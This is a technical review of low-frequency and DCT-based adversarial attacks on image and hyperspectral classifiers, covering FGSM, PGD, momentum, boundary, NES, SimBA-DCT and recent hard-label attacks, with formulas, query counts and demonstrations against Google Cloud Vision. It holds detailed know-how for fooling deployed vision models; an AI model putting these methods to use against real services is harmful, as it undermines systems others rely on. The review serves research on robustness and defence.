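# Low-Frequency and Frequency-Domain Adversarial Attacks on Image and Hyperspectral Classifiers

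## Adversarial perturbations and spatial frequency

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually invisible to people, that an attacker computes to make a classifier mislabel the image, often with high confidence. Low-frequency attacks use patterns that vary slowly across the image. Frequency-domain attacks are a broader category that compute or shape the perturbation in a transform that represents an image as waves instead of pixels. Researchers have studied both kinds of attack on ordinary photographs and on hyperspectral images, which aircraft and satellites record in many narrow wavelength bands.

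Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the altered images their name, "adversarial examples". They took an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser and found a barely visible $r$ for every image on every network they studied. The effect depends on the pattern of the change, not only on its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits almost unreadable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the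 targeted networks' accuracy to zero. Spatial frequency is one way to describe the pattern of a perturbation.

### Budgets, goals and access

Most later work turns the problem round. The attacker fixes the permitted size first and then does as much damage as possible within it:

$$\max_\delta J(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

$J$ is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives the true label $y$ a low probability, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. For an image with $D$ values, an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$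 limits the ℓ2 norm to at most $\sqrt{D}\,\varepsilon$, which is reached when every value changes by $\varepsilon$.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified these norms by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond when every pixel changes by less than that. This argument covers only very small budgets. The NeurIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks allowed 16/255, or sixteen brightness steps, and a budget of that size rests on the presumption that people will not notice the change. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, treats the norm as a proxy for perceptibility, which he calls subjective. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*,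 go further and call such norms poor perceptual measures, because they found smooth perturbations visible at 16/255.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular label, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the true one. Targeted attacks are much harder on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and Sharma and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget to 32/255 for their targeted tests.

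Attacks also differ in what the attacker can get at:

- In a white-box attack the attacker has the model itself, parameters included, and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel.
- In a query attack the attacker sees only the model's answers to chosen inputs. Some of these attacks need class probabilities, from which they estimate a gradient; others manage with the bare label.
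- In a transfer attack the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and applies it unchanged to the target.

Papers define "black-box" differently, so two "black-box" success rates may describe quite different situations. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) uses the term for both query and transfer attacks, while Sharma and colleagues use it only for transfer attacks. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) reports that white-box attacks on a ResNet, a common image network, needed as few as ten gradient computations, while the query attacks of the time needed some 10,000 to 100,000 queries. A transfer attack needs no queries, but it may fail. When Szegedy and colleagues made minimal perturbations for one small digit classifier and tested them on another with hidden layers twice as wide, only 6.6%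 fooled it. In the other direction, 20.3% did.

### Three standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as a linear function around $x$. Under this approximation, the perturbation that raises the loss most within an ℓ∞ limit of $\varepsilon$ changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

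Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one returns the image to the permitted region around the original, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t,y))\big).$$

For an ℓ∞ budget, $\Pi$ only clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from up to 100,000 random points around an image and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

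The momentum iterative method (MIM) comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It steps along a decaying sum of past gradients, $g$, instead of the latest one:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. Accumulating gradients is meant to improve transfer to other models by steadying the update direction, so that the perturbation overfits the surrogate less.

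Dong and colleagues' measurements show the trade-off. They computed untargeted perturbations on Inception v3, an image classifier, and recorded the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images that each target model misclassified. One target had undergone adversarial training, meaning that it was trained on adversarial examples, including some computed on other models.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
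|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MIM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Iterating the attack raised its success rate on the surrogate to 100% but lowered it on the other models. Adding momentum kept the 100% rate on the surrogate and more than doubled the iterated attack's transfer rates to the two ordinarily trained targets, though more than 90% of attacks on the adversarially trained model still failed. These models date from 2017, and the figures are of historical interest.

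The jump from 72.3% to 100% is also relevant to why FGSM works. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changes of size $\varepsilon$ aligned with the signs of the weights shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation does not. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in the same linear region of the network. It found that they did not, and that the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM is still useful, but its derivation is at best a rough description of how deep networks behave.

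All three methods are pixel-norm attacks, which are limited only by a norm on pixel values and can use any spatial frequency. Each formula applies the sign function to each pixel separately, so one pixel's value can increase while its neighbour's decreases. According to Guo and colleagues, attacks that search the full pixel space produce almost exclusively high-frequency noise.

### Writing an image as waves

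Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across the image; low means smooth, high means fine detail. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) makes this exact by rewriting an image as a sum of cosine waves. For one colour channel $X$ of $d \times d$ pixels, with all indices running from 0 to $d-1$, the coefficients are

$$V_{j_1,j_2} = N_{j_1}N_{j_2}\sum_{i_1}\sum_{i_2} X_{i_1,i_2}\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\big(i_1+\tfrac12\big)j_1\Big]\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\big(i_2+\tfrac12\big)j_2\Big],$$

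with $N_0=\sqrt{1/d}$ and $N_j=\sqrt{2/d}$ for every other $j$. The inverse adds the waves up again:

$$X_{i_1,i_2} = \sum_{j_1}\sum_{j_2} N_{j_1}N_{j_2}V_{j_1,j_2}\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\big(i_1+\tfrac12\big)j_1\Big]\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{d}\big(i_2+\tfrac12\big)j_2\Big].$$

The coefficient $V_{0,0}$ is $d$ times the average brightness. Larger $j_1$ and $j_2$ correspond to finer waves, so the smooth part of an image is in the top-left corner of $V$. A low-frequency attack can keep that corner and set the rest to zero. For a colour image, the attacker transforms each channel separately.

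With these scaling factors, the transform is orthonormal, meaning that its wave patterns are mutually perpendicular and each has length one. It therefore preserves ℓ2 length, $\|X\|_2 = \|V\|_2$, so an ℓ2 budget is the same in pixels and in coefficients. The transform does not preserve the ℓ∞ norm. For example, brightening every pixel by $\varepsilon$ is an ℓ∞ change of $\varepsilon$ in the image but changes one DCT coefficient by $d\varepsilon$. An attacker who adjusts coefficients under an ℓ∞ pixel budget must therefore transform back and check the pixels. The scaling also needs checking because conventions vary. The MIT course notes *Discrete Cosine Transform* put a factor of $1/N$ in the forward transform of an $N$-point signal, and the two ℓ2 lengths are not equal under that convention.

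Unlike the DCT, the discrete Fourier transform uses complex waves that combine a cosine and a sine, so each coefficient has a phase as well as an amplitude. It also treats a row of pixels as one period of a repeating pattern, with the right edge adjoining the left. If a photograph is dark on one side and bright on the other, the brightness jumps where the edges meet, which adds high frequencies that the picture itself does not contain. The DCT in effect reflects the row at its ends, so the brightness stays continuous there. *The Discrete Cosine Transform* (Strang, 1999) derives several cosine transforms from different edge rules; the one above is its DCT-2, which JPEG applies to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The Fourier transform also preserves ℓ2 length when suitably scaled.

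### Equal norms, different frequencies

One perturbation of a row of eight pixels alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ from each pixel to the next. Another is a step, with $+\varepsilon$ on the left four pixels and $-\varepsilon$ on the right four. Both change every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, so both have an ℓ∞ norm of $\varepsilon$ and an ℓ2 norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt{8}$.

Suppose we blur each row by replacing every pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, counting an end pixel twice where a neighbour is missing. In the alternating row, each average combines two values of one sign with one of the other, so every pixel shrinks to $\varepsilon/3$ in magnitude. In the step, only the two pixels beside the jump shrink to $\varepsilon/3$ in magnitude. The other six keep their values because their neighbours have the same value.

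| | Alternating | Step |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm | ε | ε |
| ℓ2 norm | 2.83ε | 2.83ε |
| ℓ∞ norm after averaging | 0.33ε | ε |
| ℓ2 norm after averaging | 0.94ε | 2.49ε |
| Share of squared ℓ2 length in the four lowest DCT frequencies | 8% | 92% |

On a longer row the step loses even less, since it still has only one jump.

The last line of the table explains the others. Averaging multiplies each DCT wave by $(1+2\cos\theta)/3$ without changing its shape, where $\theta$ is the angle through which the wave advances from one pixel to the next. For a slow wave, $\theta$ is close to zero and the factor is close to 1. For a wave that flips sign at every pixel, $\theta$ is $\pi$ and the factor is $-1/3$. Strang proves that the cosine waves are eigenvectors of the matrix of second differences, so applying that matrix rescales each wave without mixing it with the others. The same is true of the three-pixel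 average, because it equals the original row minus a third of the matrix applied to that row.

Pixel norms do not measure spatial frequency, because rearranging the pixels of a perturbation changes neither norm. The alternating row contains the same pixel values as the step in a different order, so both fit within the same budget of $\varepsilon$. Yet a blur nearly removes the alternating row and barely changes the step.

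### The hyperspectral cube

An ordinary colour image has three values at each pixel, while a hyperspectral image has many more, often a hundred or more, each recording the light in one narrow band of wavelengths. The data form a cube with two spatial axes and one wavelength axis. A slice at a fixed wavelength is a grey image of the whole scene. The values at a single pixel form its spectrum, the curve of brightness against wavelength, whose shape helps distinguish materials.

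A perturbation of a hyperspectral cube can vary independently across space and along wavelength. Spatial frequency describes how it changes between neighbouring pixels within one band, and a two-dimensional DCT of that band measures it, as for a colour channel. Variation along wavelength describes how the perturbation changes from band to band at one pixel. Suppose an attacker adds $+\varepsilon$ to the whole scene in the first band, $-\varepsilon$ in the second, and keeps alternating. The perturbation is constant within each band, so it has zero spatial frequency and spatial blurring does not weaken it, but averaging over three adjacent bands reduces its magnitude to $\varepsilon/3$. If the attacker instead repeats the same checkerboard of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ in every band, spatial blurring nearly removes the perturbation, while averaging over bands leaves it unchanged. The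 two perturbations again have equal ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

Signal-processing papers use "spectrum" to mean an image's spatial frequencies, while remote-sensing papers use it to mean wavelengths. Here "spectral" refers only to wavelength. Spatial frequency is unrelated to the frequency of the light, so a smooth (low-frequency) perturbation can appear in a blue band or an infrared one.

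## How attacks are restricted to low frequencies

Guo and colleagues restrict the attacker's search to perturbations built from the lowest DCT frequencies. Blurring an ordinary perturbation after computing it would remove much of what fooled the classifier. Restricting the search works for both white-box and query attacks.

### Gradient attacks

The attacker writes the perturbation $\Delta$ as the inverse DCT of a grid of coefficients $V$. Every entry of $V$ is zero except those in the top-left $rd \times rd$ block $v$. Here $d$ is the image width in pixels, and $r$ is the frequency ratio, the share of the frequency range kept along each axis. Gradient descent then adjusts $v$ instead of the pixels.

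For this the attacker needs to know how the loss $\ell$ (here one that the attacker wants to lower) changes with each coefficient. Raising a coefficient slightly adds a little of its wave to the image, so every pixel moves in proportion to the wave's value at that point. The effect on the loss is the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times the wave's value. That sum is the DCT formula with the gradient in place of the image:

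$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial V} = \mathrm{DCT}\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Delta}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial V}\right]_{\text{first } rd \times rd}.$$

The attacker computes the usual pixel gradient, takes its DCT and drops everything outside the first $rd \times rd$ coefficients. Because the DCT is orthonormal, the result is the steepest direction within that band for a given ℓ2 length.

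A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. At $r = 1/8$ the attacker keeps 28 × 28 coefficients in each colour channel, or 2,352 in all, one sixty-fourth of the total. The DCT wave with index $j$ repeats every $2d/j$ pixels, so the finest wave kept at $r = 1/8$ ($j = 27$) repeats about every 17 pixels. At $r = 1/32$ the finest wave repeats about every 75 pixels, a third of the image's width.

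Guo and colleagues tested how much this costs with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a white-box method from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It minimises

$$\max\!\big(Z_y - \max_{y' \neq y} Z_{y'} + \kappa,\; 0\big) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE},$$

where $Z$ holds the network's raw class scores, $y$ is the true class and MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and altered images. The first term reaches zero once some wrong class outscores the true one by $\kappa$. The second keeps the perturbation small, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Since the attack has no fixed budget, a handicap can show up either as a failure or as a larger perturbation.

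| Frequency ratio r | Values to adjust | Finest wave | Attack success rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all frequencies) | 150,528 | 2 pixels | 100% | 0.0000278 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 17 pixels | 100% | 0.0000694 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 34 pixels | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 75 pixels | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

At $r = 1/8$ the attack still succeeded on every image. The mean squared error was 2.5 times as large (Guo and colleagues round this up to "roughly 3 times"), which makes the perturbation about 1.6 times as long in the ℓ2 norm. They call such perturbations near-optimal, which seems an overstatement. At $r = 1/32$ nearly half of the attacks failed. The error in the last row is no higher than in the row above, perhaps because the average excludes the failed attacks, which would have been on the harder images.

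An attacker with full access to a single model therefore gains nothing from the restriction, because the success rate is the same at best and the perturbation is larger. The restriction helps when the attacker has to guess, as in many query attacks, which try random directions and use one query per try. Guo and colleagues drew random perturbations of a fixed ℓ2 length inside the band, added them to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often a ResNet-50's prediction changed. Noise at about $r = 1/8$ succeeded most often and unrestricted pixel noise least often. Having fewer coefficients does not fully explain this benefit, since Sharma and colleagues found no such benefit when they perturbed only high frequencies.

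### The boundary attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a query attack that needs only the model's final label. It works backwards, starting from an image that the model already gets wrong and moving towards the original:

1. For an untargeted attack, the attacker draws every pixel at random until the model's label differs from the original's. For a targeted attack, any image that the model assigns to the target class will do.
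2. The attacker draws Gaussian noise, scales it to a fraction $\delta$ of the current distance from the original, and adds it. Rescaling the result restores that distance, so this is a sideways step on a sphere centred on the original image.
3. A second, smaller step moves the image towards the original by a fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance.
4. If the model still errs, the attacker keeps the new image. If not, the attacker goes back to the previous image and draws new noise.

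The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the decision boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step $\delta$, about half of those steps should leave the image misclassified, so a much lower share means that $\delta$ is too large. The attack has converged when $\epsilon$ has shrunk to zero. Brendel and colleagues note that efficiency depends crucially on the noise distribution, and they chose a plain Gaussian because it worked surprisingly well.

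Guo and colleagues replaced that noise in step 2 with smooth noise, which they make by drawing Gaussian values for the first $rd \times rd$ DCT coefficients, setting the rest to zero and applying the inverse transform. Fewer of these candidates fail, so the attacker wastes fewer queries. The final perturbation need not be strictly band-limited. Every later step either adds smooth noise or rescales the existing perturbation, so if the starting image is ordinary pixel noise, its fine detail remains in the result, scaled down.

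The best $r$ differed between images and changed during the attack. With larger values, the error fell quickly for the first 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while smaller values were slower at first but eventually produced perturbations with a low error. Guo and colleagues therefore chose $r$ with Hyperband, a tuning method that runs several settings side by side and repeatedly drops the worst. They started several runs at each of $r$ = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and Hyperband discarded the less successful half every 500 iterations until one frequency ratio remained.

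Every image the attack produces along the way is already misclassified, so the attack counts as successful only when the perturbation is within a size limit. The limit here was a mean squared error of 0.001, which for a 224-pixel colour image equals an ℓ2 length of 12.27, or a root-mean-square change of about eight brightness steps per value. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, the low-frequency version needed a median of 1,128 queries to meet this limit, and the pixel version needed 4,020. To reach a stricter average ℓ2 length of 6.98, the low-frequency version needed 2,926 queries on average and the pixel version 14,217.

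Smooth noise accounts for only part of that saving. The pixel version makes two queries per iteration, one after the sideways step and one after the step inwards. Guo and colleagues fixed $\delta$ at 0.2 in the low-frequency version and dropped the first query. The pixel version's 4,020 queries are therefore 2,010 iterations, and at one query each the gap would shrink from almost fourfold to a little under twofold. A fair test would fix $\delta$ in both versions, but the paper does not report one. The two versions differed more sharply in whether the attack worked at all. Against JPEG compression and reduced bit depth, only the low-frequency version made progress.

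The same team also tried the attack on the 2018 version of Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of concepts for an image. They counted an attack as successful if a concept not on the original list took first place with a mean squared error of at most 0.001. On a photograph that the service had labelled "dog breed", the low-frequency attack moved "close-up" to the top, and the perturbation was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The pixel version had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000 queries. This was a demonstration and does not provide a success rate.

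### Natural evolution strategies

If the service also returns class probabilities, the attacker can estimate a gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did so with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without derivatives. The attacker draws $n$ noise patterns $u_i$, adds and subtracts each one, and compares the two probabilities that the model $P$ gives to the target class $y$:

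$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(y \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

Each bracket measures how steeply the probability rises along one pattern, and the sum gives more weight to the patterns that raise it most. The attacker then takes a projected gradient descent step using the sign of the estimate instead of the true gradient's. With an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, targeted attacks on an Inception v3 network succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries. When Ilyas and colleagues showed the attacker only the top label and no probabilities, the median rose to 2.7 million. They also used a variant of the method for what they describe as the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision.

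The low-frequency version again changes only the noise. The attacker draws each $u_i$ from the first $rd \times rd$ coefficients, so the estimate $\hat{g}$ is a sum of smooth patterns and is also smooth. Guo and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is also low-frequency, but this is only approximately true if the attack takes signed steps, as the method of Ilyas and colleagues does. The sign of a smooth wave is a square wave, which is flat except for jumps where the smooth wave crosses zero, and these jumps contain high frequencies. The perturbation still stays mostly low-frequency. In the eight-pixel example above, a step with a single jump had 92% of its squared length in the four lowest frequencies.

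NES was much less sensitive to the frequency ratio than the boundary attack, and Guo and colleagues used $r = 1/2$ for every image. This keeps waves as short as four pixels and a quarter of the coefficients, far more than the 1/64 that suited random noise. They computed targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and a limit of 100,000 queries:

| | Pixel noise | Low-frequency noise |
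|---|---|---|
| Median queries | 22,389 | 12,444 |
| Mean queries | 31,879 | 17,558 |
| Attack success rate | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| Mean ℓ2 length | 6.85 | 6.92 |

This comparison is better controlled than the one for the boundary attack because the two versions share the same code, budget and number of queries per iteration. The distribution of query counts covers only successful runs, so any bias favors the pixel version, which failed on more images. The pixel version's median is higher here than in the original NES paper, probably because the budget is smaller and the network is different.

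### One wave at a time

Both attacks above mix thousands of waves in every draw, while *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) tries one at a time. Its method, SimBA, needs the model's probabilities and takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker picks a random direction $q$ from a list, adds $\epsilon q$ to the image and queries the model for the probability of the true class. If the probability falls, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting $\epsilon q$ and discards the direction if that also fails. This repeats until the top label changes. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead keeps changes that raise the target class's probability.

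The list can hold single pixel values, or it can hold DCT waves, in which case the method is called SimBA-DCT. Both lists are orthonormal, so the accepted steps add up by Pythagoras's theorem. After $k$ accepted steps,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{k} .$$

The attacker therefore knows the size of the perturbation without measuring it, and can trade the number of queries against that size by changing $\epsilon$. At the experiments' value of $\epsilon = 0.2$, a hundred accepted steps give an ℓ2 length of 2. A step of 0.2 in the pixel list changes one colour value of one pixel by 51 out of 255 brightness levels, while a step of the same length in the DCT list is spread over the whole 224 × 224 image and changes no pixel by more than about half a level.

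SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has used them all up without success. If the eighth applies along each axis, as in the earlier paper, the first list contains 2,352 waves. On a ResNet-50, one sign or the other lowered the true class's probability for 98% of randomly chosen low-frequency waves, compared with 73% of single pixel values, and the waves lowered it faster. The totals over 1,000 ImageNet photographs show what this is worth:

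| | SimBA, pixels | SimBA-DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: median queries | 944 | 582 |
| Untargeted: mean queries | 1,665 | 1,283 |
| Untargeted: mean ℓ2 length | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Untargeted: attack success rate | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Targeted: median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| Targeted: mean queries | 7,899 | 8,824 |
| Targeted: mean ℓ2 length | 9.53 | 7.04 |
| Targeted: attack success rate | 100% | 96.5% |

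For a typical image, the waves needed about a third fewer queries and gave a smaller perturbation. In the targeted attack, however, a few images took far longer, which raised the mean number of queries even though the median fell. On some of these images SimBA-DCT had not succeeded after 60,000 queries, although the pixel version succeeded on every image. Guo and colleagues attribute these failures to the low-frequency limit and compare them to the failures of the Carlini-Wagner attack at small $r$. They suggest choosing the band separately for each image but do not try it in this paper.

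The advantage also depends on the size of the image. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide, the median targeted attack took 297 queries with pixels and 312 with waves, so the DCT did not help. A 32-pixel image has 3,072 values, not many more than the 2,352 that remain of a 224-pixel image at $r = 1/8$.

The 2019 paper also returned to Google Cloud Vision, trying to remove the top three concepts from the service's list for each of 50 random images. SimBA, apparently in its pixel form, succeeded on 70% of the images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 per image at the time. The low-frequency boundary attack succeeded on 25%. SimBA used the confidence scores and the boundary attack did not, so the result shows the value of scores more than the effect of frequency. The paper's list of rival methods also calls for caution, because it gives the low-frequency boundary attack an average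 of 30,000 queries. That figure equals the attack's full allowance and is far above the averages reported a year earlier.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes SimBA as a strong baseline among black-box attacks, with either a pixel or a DCT basis.

### Weighting frequencies instead of cutting them off

Later attacks that see only the top label have reduced the number of queries much further, mostly by simplifying the search. RayS (2020) assigns each pixel value a sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and looks for the pattern of signs $s$ for which the altered image $x + \rho s$ is misclassified at the smallest distance $\rho$. It starts with all signs positive, which brightens the whole image, then flips the signs in each half of the list of values, each quarter, and so on, keeping the flips that help. Measuring the distance for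 each candidate takes several queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of them by testing two candidates at the same distance. If only one fools the model, that one is better, and the attacker doesn't need to measure either candidate's exact distance to the decision boundary.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such attacks waste queries by starting from a poor direction. To find a better one, they first measured how sensitive several models are to each frequency. They cut 1,000 ImageNet photographs into small blocks, typically 8 × 8 pixels, and took the DCT of each block. They added noise to the same coefficient in every block and recorded the model's loss. Repeating this for each coefficient gives a sensitivity curve, which falls unevenly from low to high frequencies.

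An attacker who does not know the target model cannot measure its curve, so the attack uses a stand-in, the image itself:

1. Convert the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and take the DCT of every block.
2. For each coefficient, compute its variance across the blocks of this one image.
3. Draw Gaussian noise with those variances, one value per coefficient per block.
4. Transform back and keep only the sign at each pixel value.

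None of this requires a query. Natural photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the noise does too, and the signs form patches about as wide as a block. There is no frequency mask, so high frequencies remain possible, but they receive little weight.

The stand-in is a good match for only some models. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the correlation between the sensitivity curve and the image variances was between 0.81 and 0.93 in all three channels. For a ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel. The paper describes the correlation as strong for both models, and reports that models are much more sensitive to brightness than to colour. For an adversarially trained network, the brightness correlation was 0.70 and both colour correlations were negative.

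Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that their starting signs match the signs of the true gradient more often than chance. The proof uses the arcsine law, by which the product of the signs of two zero-mean Gaussian variables with correlation $c$ has expected value $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin c$. If the noise and the gradient had a correlation of 0.1, their signs would match at about 53% of the values instead of 50%. But the proof assumes a positive correlation, and there is no reason to expect one from the procedure. A sample of the Gaussian noise is exactly as likely as its negative, so the noise's average correlation with any fixed gradient is zero, whatever the variances. Choosing the variances well can only make large correlations, positive or negative, more common.

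The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. For each starting direction, the table gives the median ℓ∞ distance at which it first fools a ResNet-50, and its success rate on the vision transformer after at most 500 queries with two ways of continuing the search. The first is ADBA's halving. The second, which Liu and colleagues designed for their patches, always flips a run of equal signs together. With blocks 8 pixels wide, this leaves about 11,000 units to decide instead of 150,000.

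| Starting direction | Median distance, ResNet-50 | Success with halving | Success with whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pixel noise | 0.341 | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Whole image brighter (ADBA) | 0.339 | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Alternating runs of + and − | 0.072 | 63.5% | 82.5% |
| Random coloured squares | 0.083 | 75.5% | 81.5% |
| Noise with the image's variances | 0.069 | 75.5% | 85.5% |

Alternating runs of plus and minus signs do not depend on the image, but their median distance is almost as short as that of the noise with the image's variances. Most of the improvement over pixel noise therefore seems to come from using coarse patches, and less from the image's statistics. Smoother changes are not always better, since brightening the whole image is the smoothest change possible and starts about five times as far away. The new starting direction does no better than ADBA's own with ADBA's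 halving, and does better only when the search keeps the patches whole. Each success rate comes from 200 images, so the three-point lead over alternating runs amounts to six images.

The complete attack also picks a block size for each image, which takes about 15 queries on ordinary models, and compares two kinds of starting direction. Block size matters for the same reason as $r$ did in 2018, and the best value again varied. It was 4 pixels for the vision transformer and 16 for an adversarially trained network. Against a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. With 1,000 queries the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%, and by 5,000 both attacks had succeeded on every image, so the advantage is speed. These results are for untargeted attacks, and Liu and colleagues expect their starting direction to be less useful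 for reaching a chosen class.

On Google Cloud Vision at the same budget, Liu and colleagues report success on every test image with a median of 21 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. Comparing those 21 queries with the thousand in Guo and colleagues' 2018 test would exaggerate the progress, because changing every value by 0.05 gives a mean squared error of 0.0025, two and a half times what that test allowed. The 2018 test also required a new concept to appear on the list.

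Liu and colleagues also tested attacks that use a model's sensitivity curve. One variant put all the noise into the single frequency to which a ResNet-50 was most sensitive. Compared with the image-based noise, this raised the success rate on the ResNet-50 by 8.5 percentage points with 50 queries and by 5 points with 500, but lowered it on the vision transformer by 21 points. A milder variant, which sampled from the whole of a model's curve, also did worse on the transformer when it had not been fitted to it, losing 8 and 5 points. Similarly, *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) describes the DCT as a particularly efficient source of directions for SimBA when the attacker knows nothing about the target, but describes directions taken from a surrogate model as possibly more efficient if the surrogate is close enough to the target.

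## When low-frequency perturbations transfer between models

A transfer attack makes no queries to the target model, so smooth perturbations help only if they fool it more often. There were signs of this by 2018, when Sharma and two colleagues won the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses by blurring the gradient at every step of an iterative attack. Blurring favours low frequencies, but it also leaves the attacker with fewer independent values to adjust, which might by itself keep a perturbation from overfitting the surrogate. Sharma and colleagues designed their 2019 experiment to separate these effects and to find out when restricting perturbations to low frequencies helps.

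### Four masks of equal size

The attack was the momentum iterative method (MIM), with a frequency mask applied to the perturbation $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{Mask}(\mathrm{DCT}(\delta))\big).$$

Mask sets the unwanted coefficients to zero, and IDCT is the inverse transform. The attacker follows the gradient $\nabla_\delta J(x+\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta), y)$, so each step accounts for the mask, and then masks the final perturbation.

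The images were $d = 299$ pixels wide. With $n = 128$, the low mask keeps the first 128 × 128 coefficients of each colour channel, or $128^2/299^2 \approx 18.3\%$ of them. The other masks keep about the same number from elsewhere in the grid. The high mask keeps every coefficient with at least one index above $\sqrt{d^2-n^2}$, which leaves exactly $n^2$. The middle mask drops equal numbers of coefficients from the low and high ends. The appendix by Sharma and colleagues gives the construction, from which the bands at $n = 128$ follow:

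| Mask | Coefficients kept | Wave length along the finer axis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Both indices below 128 | 4.7 pixels or longer |
| Middle | Larger index between about 191 and 230 | 2.6 to 3.1 pixels |
| High | Larger index above about 270 | 2.0 to 2.2 pixels |
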